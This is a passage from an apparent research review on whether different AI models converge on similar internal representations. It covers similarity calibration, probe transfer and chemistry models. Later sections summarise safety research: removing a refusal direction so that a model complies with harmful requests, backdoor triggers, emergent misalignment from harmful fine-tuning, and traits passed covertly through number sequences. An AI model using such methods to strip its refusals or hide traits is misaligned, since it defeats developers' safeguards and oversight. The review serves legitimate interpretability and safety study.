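Larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Chance CKA rises with layer width, as the comparison of image classifiers showed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies a similar problem with depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

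The paper's remedy is to shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, then repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. Many such shuffles give a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything chance could easily produce scores 0.

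The paper applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs. The paper concludes that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. A version of CKA restricted to nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the distances to those neighbours still differ between models.

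The paper also compared language models with video models of four sizes. Neighbour overlap rose with the ability of the language model only for the two larger video models. The smaller ones seemed to limit the overlap whichever language model the researchers chose. This fits the limit that Huh and colleagues proposed, and is the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity were enough to make models alike. However, smaller video models usually fit their training data less well.

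### How calibration reversed a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the loss of the CKA trend may come from the method of calibration. For one pair of layers, the average CKA after shuffling is

√(d_A d_B) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of inputs and d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the layers. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions over which a layer spreads its variance. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both layers, chance CKA is about 0.1.

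The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the best real match. One layer with a very high effective dimension can therefore raise a larger model's threshold. Suppose the best CKA rises from 0.40 in a small model to 0.45 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The calibrated score then falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

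This happened with LLaMA-1, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models. A value of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls. For LLaMA-1, calibration changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. They had used the effective dimensions of the individual models to predict a drop before computing any scores that involved the new models.

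| Language models | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia because the original score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while the threshold rose by 0.006.

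The reversal in LLaMA-1 is weak evidence for or against convergence, because the comparison has only three model sizes and even a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six. The reversal persisted when Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, so taking the maximum first isn't its only source. The trend was then −0.88, although they had predicted that it would keep its sign.

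When the researchers instead chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. But for BLOOMZ at the middle layer, the sign depended on whether they limited extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. The calibrated CKA trend was 0.70 with the limit and −1.00 without it, and the trend in neighbour overlap also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92. Whether the overall geometry of vision and language models converges with size therefore remains open, and even the more robust trend in neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the data.

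### Neighbours, trees and distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA takes in the whole set of inputs instead of small neighbourhoods, and it depends on actual distances instead of only on which inputs are close. Either difference could explain why CKA's trend is less robust. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with links of the shortest possible total length. It covers the whole set, but the finished tree doesn't include the lengths of those links.

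Across the same 204 pairs of models, the share of links common to both models' trees rose with model size, even after calibration. This share had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole set.

Tree overlap mostly repeats the result for nearest neighbours, so it is a less global measure than it seems. In the example with four pictures, two of the three links in model A's tree join the cat to the dog and the car to the lorry, and only the third connects animals with vehicles. Shi and colleagues proved that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half the tree. In the vision–language pairs they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were of this kind. Models also shared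 more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but they couldn't establish that this part of the overlap grows with size.

You and colleagues give stronger evidence about distances. They reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link according to how much the two models disagreed about its length:

credit = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ).

Here d_A and d_B are the rescaled distances, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length leaves 39% of the credit. On average, the calibrated neighbour score kept 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01. The scores for trees fell almost identically.

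Some drop in the agreement scores is inevitable, because a stricter test can only lower them. The rise in agreement with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Larger vision and language models agree more on which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they also agree more on the exact distances between inputs.

The models differ about which pairs are further apart, not just about how much further. If one model merely stretched large distances more than the other, both would still put the distances in the same order, and an increasing curve would account for the disagreement. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. Allowing any increasing curve explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a straight line did.

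### Larger test sets, finer distinctions

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a different kind of car, and two models can agree on it because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures. It gives the example of a large set in which the two models make different but reasonable choices. The vision model picks a car in the same pose, and the language model picks a caption about the same model of car.

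DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when compared on 1,024 pictures, but only 0.8% on 15 million. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. The 0.8% overlap is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the models retain some real agreement. However, the remaining matches were mostly near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

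Some agreement remains on large test sets. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same large sets. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable.

Shi and colleagues confirmed this pattern on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned images. As the sets grew, median overlap at ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. If overlap varies as a power of set size, the median exponent for these pairs was −0.57. Overlap fell more slowly between two vision models (−0.21) and hardly fell between two Pythia models with different random seeds (−0.01). The Pythia models therefore agreed on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones.

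These results are consistent with those of Huh and colleagues, whose ten neighbours out of 1,024 were already about 1% of the set. They show that the original experiment measured coarse agreement. The tendency of stronger language models to agree more with DINOv2 is coarse too. With a million pictures, it disappeared when ten counted as neighbours but came back when 1% of the set did.

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test to 55 language models. Among newer models, agreement with vision models levelled off while scores on tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic kept rising, which broke the trend that older models had suggested. The trend partly held when the researchers measured ability by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, or by how well models predicted Wikipedia text. Those measures are closer to what language models learn in pretraining, so agreement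 with vision models may depend more on how well a language model fits ordinary text than on its ability to reason.

Longer captions helped only up to a point. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs with the help of an AI model. Agreement between vision and language stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. It stayed below the level that two vision models reach with each other, by an amount that depended on the measure:

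- CKA reached 83–92% of that level.
- The rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances reached 51–58%.
- The same rank correlation within single classes, such as one breed of dog, reached 77–85%.

Koepke and colleagues interpret these results as agreement on coarse categories and disagreement on fine structure. The ImageNet figures fit this interpretation less well than the neighbour scores do, because agreement within classes came closer to the level for two vision models than agreement over all pairs did. Another test, which kept only the strongest directions of variation in each model, supports the interpretation better. The rank correlation was highest, at 0.75, with three directions, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

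Given the same captions, six language models from different families ordered images within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The compression account would attribute disagreement on fine detail to models that lack room for it and therefore keep different parts, but this doesn't explain why language models agree with one another on these details and differ from vision models. The kind of input and what training on it rewards separate the two groups.

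### Agreement before training

Language models can resemble one another before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and found a higher CKA between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). The CKA values alone are hard to interpret, because the models' layers have more units than there were problems, which inflates chance scores. But neighbour overlap, with a chance level below 0.01, was also higher before training (0.592) than after (0.435).

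A plausible reason for the high score is that a network with random weights passes on many of the similarities in its input. Two problems that share most of their words will tend to produce similar activity in any such network. The paper attributes the score to the models' shared transformer design.

Learned convergence means that training has made models more alike than they were at the start, but in this study training made them less alike. Calibration by shuffling removes similarity that is unrelated to the particular inputs, but it can't distinguish learned similarity from the similarity between untrained models, because both depend on those inputs and would disappear under shuffling.

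Training doesn't always reduce agreement. The image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues became much more alike as they trained, but they shared an architecture, a dataset and a task, whereas the language models had different training text and recipes. The language-model finding is also a weaker objection to comparisons of vision and language, because pixels and words have no obvious similarity for random networks to preserve. There, a rise in agreement with ability among trained models is still evidence that learning contributes.

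In the trained models, agreement depended heavily on the layer. *Convergence Without Understanding* divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models may therefore represent a problem similarly at first but compute the answer differently.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Arithmetic was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed have to do it similarly, but this explanation came only after the result was known.

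### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models that predict the behaviour of matter provide a further test, because they learn from very different descriptions of the same objects. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 of them in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some take as input a line of text encoding a molecule's atoms and bonds, others take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. The study also included general language models.

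For small molecules, some text-based models agreed with position-based ones more than vision models agree with language models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the molecules in this test were close to their most stable shape, so the list of bonds nearly determines the atoms' positions. This resembles the case Huh and colleagues analysed, where each event has one picture and one caption. Agreement between sequence-based and structure-based protein models was almost twice as strong, and a protein's sequence likewise largely determines its structure.

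Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were also more similar to the best model, UMA Medium, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Shared training data may explain this, rather than accuracy or size. UMA trained on several datasets, including the one that supplied the test materials. Other models trained on that dataset would be expected both to predict its energies better and to resemble UMA more. On small molecules, MACE-OFF was an exception because it predicted energies well but had little in common with the other accurate models.

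Edamadaka and colleagues then compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Most of the models that take atomic positions as input had been trained on inorganic materials, so the familiar inputs were materials and the unfamiliar ones were a collection of large, varied molecules.

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate models | Similar to one another | Almost none |
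| Inaccurate models | Each different | Nearly all similar |
| Models group by | Training data | Architecture |

Edamadaka and colleagues measured similarity partly by how well closeness between inputs in one model predicts closeness in another, in each direction. For the materials, inaccurate models often carried almost unrelated information. For the molecules, closeness in nearly every model predicted closeness in nearly every other. They describe the result for molecules as a collapse onto a representation that lacks important information.

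The models agreed more on the overall structure of the unfamiliar molecules than on that of the materials, but they agreed less on which molecules were near neighbours. The claim that information is missing rests mainly on the models' poor predictions. The representations occupied an estimated ten or so dimensions for both collections, so the collapse did not show up as a loss of dimensions.

The level of detail at which models are compared matters here too. Shi and colleagues point out that Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in two types of model, Orb-v3 and MACE, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues found some versions of Orb-v3 strongly aligned with MACE. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in a structure, which may hide the differences. They also used different data and did not calibrate their scores in the way described above.

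### Agreeing because information is missing

Ethanol and dimethyl ether each have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but the atoms are connected differently. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C. A model that only counts the atoms of each element would represent both substances identically, so it couldn't tell them apart. Two such models could still agree perfectly over thousands of molecules, with a CKA of 1. Two models that do distinguish the substances might also have a CKA of 1, if they separate them in the same way.

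A similarity score can't distinguish these cases because it compares the models only with each other. Distinguishing them requires an independent check, such as whether the shared part of the representations predicts a property of the molecules that neither model was given in training. If it does, the models share useful information. If it doesn't, they may be alike only because they have lost the same distinctions.

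The difference matters for the compression account because a good compressor also discards information, dropping whatever matters least for its objective. With only a few bits available, counting atoms might be the best choice, and agreement on it would then support the account. The collapse on unfamiliar molecules was different because the models lost details they needed to predict energy.

A lack of capacity can't explain that loss, because each model used the same parameters and the same number of units for molecules as for materials. The models had not learned which features of large molecules matter, and their representations kept only what their architectures happened to pick up. That would also explain why the models grouped by architecture on the molecules and by training data on the materials.

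### What else changes with size

None of these studies separates the effect of capacity from the effects of data, objective and quality of fit. The language models that agreed most with vision models were larger, but they also predicted text better, and newer models have usually been trained on more of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* that measurements of released models can't settle causal questions, because architecture, data, training recipe and scale vary together.

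The Pythia language models come closest to a controlled comparison, since all sizes were trained on the same text with the same objective. Their agreement with vision models rose with size, and calibration hardly changed the trend. Differences in data or objective therefore can't explain it, but the larger Pythia models also fit the text better and have more and wider layers.

Two versions of the chemistry model Orb V3 are almost the same size, with 25.5 million and 25.6 million parameters. Training penalised the first when rotating a structure changed its predictions in ways that physics doesn't allow, and it came to resemble models with rotational symmetry built in. The second had no such penalty and resembled those models only weakly. The versions also differ in how they calculate forces, so the penalty may not be the only cause. Still, models of nearly equal capacity can differ greatly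 in how closely they resemble other models. Conversely, Edamadaka and colleagues found that models from one family were very similar at different sizes, but these models also shared a design and, in many cases, their training data.

The rise in agreement with size also does not necessarily count against the compression account. Even language models with billions of parameters are too small to memorise their training text, so comparisons by size are between models that all lack capacity, to different degrees, and don't show what happens when a language model has capacity to spare. A larger language model might agree better with a vision model because it has added distinctions that the vision model already makes, as the water-filling rule would allow, or because both are approaching the best available representation, as the capacity hypothesis holds.

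Comparing language models with one another could help separate these explanations. Shi and colleagues did this for Pythia models with different random seeds, but only at 410 million parameters. Repeating the comparison at every size, at matched loss and on both coarse and fine neighbours, would show whether capacity itself makes separate runs more alike.

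## Truth, refusal and harm inside different language models

Two language models can represent general text similarly but still store a particular concept differently. This matters for AI safety because researchers who learn to detect harmful requests inside one model would like to reuse the method on others. The compression account predicts that separately trained models will have similar representations of concepts that are common in human text and useful for predicting it, such as truth and harm. It also predicts that representations will vary for distinctions that one developer adds late in training or that a model rarely needs.

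### Finding a direction and moving it to another model

To find how a model represents truth, researchers give it true and false statements and record its activity at one layer, usually at the last token. The simplest estimate of the truth direction is Δμ, the difference between the average activity vectors for true and false statements. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a classifier that scores each activity vector h by a weighted sum, wᵀh. They often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

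These methods can yield different directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) connect them with the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ describes how much statements with the same truth value vary. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, but statements of the same kind have variance 1 on the first and 9 on the second. The mean difference is (1, 1). At λ = 0 the formula gives (1, 1/9), which relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate. As λ grows, the direction returns to the mean difference.

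Researchers can score a model's activity along a direction to read a concept, or add the direction to that activity to steer the model and observe whether its behaviour changes.

To test whether a second model shares the concept, researchers run both models on the same neutral sentences and fit a map between their activity. The fitting uses no labels for the concept, so a transferred direction works only if both models encode the concept in corresponding places. Reading the concept with a probe and steering the model require different transfer rules. If model B is a copy of model A with the second coordinate multiplied by 4, a steering step of (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 4) in B. But a probe that adds A's two coordinates must weight B's by (1, ¼) to give the same score. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector.

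### Truth and harmful requests

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested six chat models of roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. The six models form 30 pairs of source and target. They found each direction by mean difference and mapped it from source to target with a rotation fitted on 600 neutral sentences.

| What the probe detects | Target model's own probe (AUROC) | Transferred probe (AUROC) |
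|---|---|---|
| Harm, in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe requests, in XSTest | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficulty of maths problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| True answers, in TruthfulQA | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model gives in to a user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The transferred probes kept at least 94% of the target's own above-chance performance on harm and difficulty, and 86% on truth. Alarming words alone don't explain the result on harm. On another set of harmful and harmless requests, two classifiers that used only the text scored 0.76, compared with 0.95 for the transferred probes. On 100 harmless prompts containing trigger words, the text classifiers wrongly flagged 22% and 43%, while the transferred probe flagged none.

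Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps. These matched the neutral sentences better than a rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but transferred the probes less well because they shrank some directions more than others. So a better overall match between two models need not mean a better match on a given concept. Averaging the directions from several other model families closed 38% to 46% of the remaining gap wherever there was room for improvement. We would expect this if each model's direction combines a shared part with a deviation of its own.

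Sadeghi and Becker found similar sharing between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. When they transferred probes for truth and sentiment from one model to another, the probes kept 81% to 91% of the target's above-chance performance.

Both studies took true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so the shared direction may represent something narrower than truth in general. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, even within the same model. Training on several datasets helped, though only slightly in the GPT-2 models.

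Other probes generalise further. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes were 96% and 99% accurate in two Llama 2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a control for this test. A classifier given only the wording was 50% accurate. Two other transfers between datasets did not follow this pattern.

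Models may also share information about truth but use different mechanisms to process it. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how well they indicate whether an answer is faithful to its context. The scores correlated at only 0.10 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different base models. Rotating one model's probes to fit the other improved the match, but it was still weaker than between models in the same family.

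The results for truth and harm fit the prediction that common, useful concepts should be shared, but they don't show that compression is the reason. All the models in the two transfer studies had received chat training, and most chat training teaches models to detect harmful requests. Similar safety training could therefore have produced the shared direction for harm. Comparing the same model families before chat training would help separate the two explanations. Neither study varied model size systematically, so the results don't show whether limited capacity matters.

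### Reading a concept and acting on it

A model can represent a concept without using it. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this for whether a model will answer a problem correctly. Probes trained on one model predicted another's correctness with 66% accuracy, only slightly above the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the directions that carried this information, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed, so the models' answers hardly depended on it.

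The last row of the table above, on giving in to a user's opinion, also concerns the model's own behaviour. A logistic probe, which adjusts for noisy directions, fell further there, from 0.82 to 0.62. This is partly because the models give in on different prompts. Their agreement on which ones was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one matched subset of prompts, this disagreement accounted for 98% of the mean-difference probe's drop, but over all 300 prompts most of the drop came from the direction itself. So two models might both represent that a user holds an opinion and still differ in when they defer to it.

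Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two while holding constant how much each intervention disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text. For truth and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction was, in all three models and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering also transferred less well between models than reading did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. Similarly, probes transferred well through Alpman and Altun's maps, but preliminary attempts to write the mapped activity back into a model failed the criteria they had set.

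Steering can also work in some cases and hardly at all in others. Sadeghi and Becker found a direction for "unknown" and used it to steer models toward declining to answer factual questions. When a model got a question wrong and its answers varied between attempts, refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. When it kept repeating the same wrong answer, they rose by only 2 to 5. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a correct one, even when the model could produce the correct answer on another attempt.

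### Refusal

Harm is a property of a request, while developers teach models a refusal policy after pretraining. If the compression account is right, models should therefore differ more in how they represent refusal than in how they represent harm. Earlier work found that a single direction can control refusal within a model, and several studies have tried to transfer such directions between models.

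Steering vectors transfer more easily between related models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) mapped steering vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 into the 8-billion version. In most cases they changed its behaviour about as much as its own vectors did. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the map was a least-squares fit on 100,000 random tokens, and a vector from GPT-2 Large reduced toxic output in GPT-2 XL by the same 20% to 25%. Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so these results are only weak evidence about models from unrelated developers.

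The strongest claim of transfer between unrelated model families concerns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Upadhyay and colleagues describe experiments by one of their co-authors, Narmeen Oozeer, and others. A small neural network mapped a vector from Qwen 0.5B into a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, where the vector reduced the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, transferred vectors typically performed within 5% to 10% of the target model's own vectors. That range covers all seven together, so it doesn't establish how well refusal transferred. The summary also comes from a paper whose policy proposal depends on such transfer.

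*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) likewise reports that a linear map transfers steering vectors between diverse models, including from small to large ones. Its main comparison, with an unsteered model, shows that the mapped vector has an effect, but a random vector of the same size might have one too.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B had no effect in Llama 3 8B. The paper concludes that the direction is specific to models like LLaDA, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But the researchers apparently inserted the direction into Llama without first mapping it to Llama's coordinates. Since the two models' coordinates don't correspond, the transfer would probably have failed even if both models represented refusal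 in the same way.

Comparing languages within a model gives better evidence that refusal depends on safety training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) removes the refusal direction found in one language and measures how often the model then complies with harmful requests in another. Removing the English direction raised compliance to nearly 100% in all the languages tested, and removing the Belarusian direction worked almost as well. Removing the directions from Bashkir and Tajik, where safety training had only a weak effect, raised compliance in English to just 6% and 33%. A model thus lacks a clear refusal direction in languages where training has not established one, although it may still recognise harm in them.

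If Oozeer's result holds for refusal, it would be evidence against the expectation that what models learn after pretraining varies between them. But developers teach refusal with similar examples and for similar requests, and this training can build on a concept of harm that each model already has. Refusal could therefore be represented alike in many models even if pretraining doesn't favour the distinction. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require models from the same pretraining run with deliberately different refusal policies.

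### Misbehaviour learned from narrow data

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning one base model on different harmful datasets produced models with very similar internal directions for misbehaviour, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

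In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found that versions of one model fine-tuned on different harmful data share some of the attention heads that contribute to misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model along its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing each version's top five with the original model's heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions, though these tests used only nine prompts.

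The agreement depends on the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment directions from a wider range of datasets, again making each comparison within one base model.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
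| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the same bad advice as code halved the similarity. Removing the wrong direction could also increase misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. So even with identical starting weights, there may be no single direction for misbehaviour.

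Li, Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behaved worse on prompts that lay closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. The pattern held for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. If those families place prompts at similar distances, the same bad data should make them misbehave on the same prompts. Emergent misalignment could then be shared across families without a common direction, but the study did not compare these distances across families.

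The most careful test across unrelated families is *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families*. Syed (2026) fine-tuned one small model (1 to 3 billion parameters) from each of four families, Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral, on the same insecure code. Syed then counted how many answers to 115 non-coding prompts contained code or referred to insecure coding, which is only one symptom of misalignment. Subtracting a model's own activation direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. Random directions of the same size hardly changed the count in three of the models, but the comparison was less clear in Gemma.

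Mapped directions also reduced the count by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve pairs, but random directions and directions at right angles to the mapped one did about as well. Syed suggests that the target models are easy to disturb near the misaligned behaviour. The mapped vectors may also have been larger, which would have made the random vectors matched to them larger too. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that the four families share a specific direction for misbehaviour. It also casts doubt on claims of successful steering that lack such controls.

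### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loves owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. If the student started from the same original model as the teacher, it often began naming owls as its favourite animal.

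The effect is usually much weaker when the student is a different model from the teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to love cats, wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama 3.1 8B student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run.

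Abilities can behave in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 student got better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated instructions from a Qwen3.6 teacher that had learned to count them. A Nemotron student reached 9.5% accuracy, practically the same as its control's 9.3%. The task was not too hard for Nemotron, which reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

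A simple calculation explains why a shared start matters. Let teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and let Δ be the change that gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how small changes in the parameters alter the outputs that the student will imitate. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

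Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whatever outputs it imitates, unless those outputs are unaffected by the teacher's change. If the teacher acquired the trait in one gradient step, the student's step also improves its performance on the trait. When the models start from different parameters, the student's J is different, and nothing guarantees that the overlap is positive.

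*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the original proof guarantees this only for a first step near the shared starting point. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to longer training and argue that part of the helpful overlap persists.

Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this with small digit classifiers in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs. The student's updates were only very slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average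 cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to chance (10%), although the student copied the extra outputs just as well.

In language models, the trait may pass from teacher to student as a steering vector, a roughly constant shift in the model's activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt to love cats produces such a shift in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar one. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. The shift makes a model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it chooses. Only a model with the same link between cats and numbers can recover the preference from the numbers. Blank and colleagues also found that OLMo's own vectors for the traits made Qwen's number sequences harder for OLMo to predict.

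In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) asked whether this link depends on meaning, as it would if a model associated cats with the number nine because of their nine lives. They added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should weaken a meaningful association. Accidental connections in the weights therefore seem to carry much of the signal.

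### Exceptions to the shared-start rule

Subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences from small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
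|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, but it was usually far weaker between different models. Most of the effect disappeared even between models with the same starting weights if their training data came in a different order. The links specific to each model must therefore depend on how training proceeds as well as on the starting weights.

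The teacher's preference did transfer between different models, in 26 of 30 pairs, when Tang and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of a list of numbers. In the main comparison, students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. These probabilities include a value for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When the student received probabilities for only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names greatly reduced the transfer. Between Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, almost none of it remained in the direction tested. The part of the signal that transfers easily between models therefore seems to be largely the meaningful part. Earlier studies also transferred preferences between model families more readily through ordinary text than through numbers.

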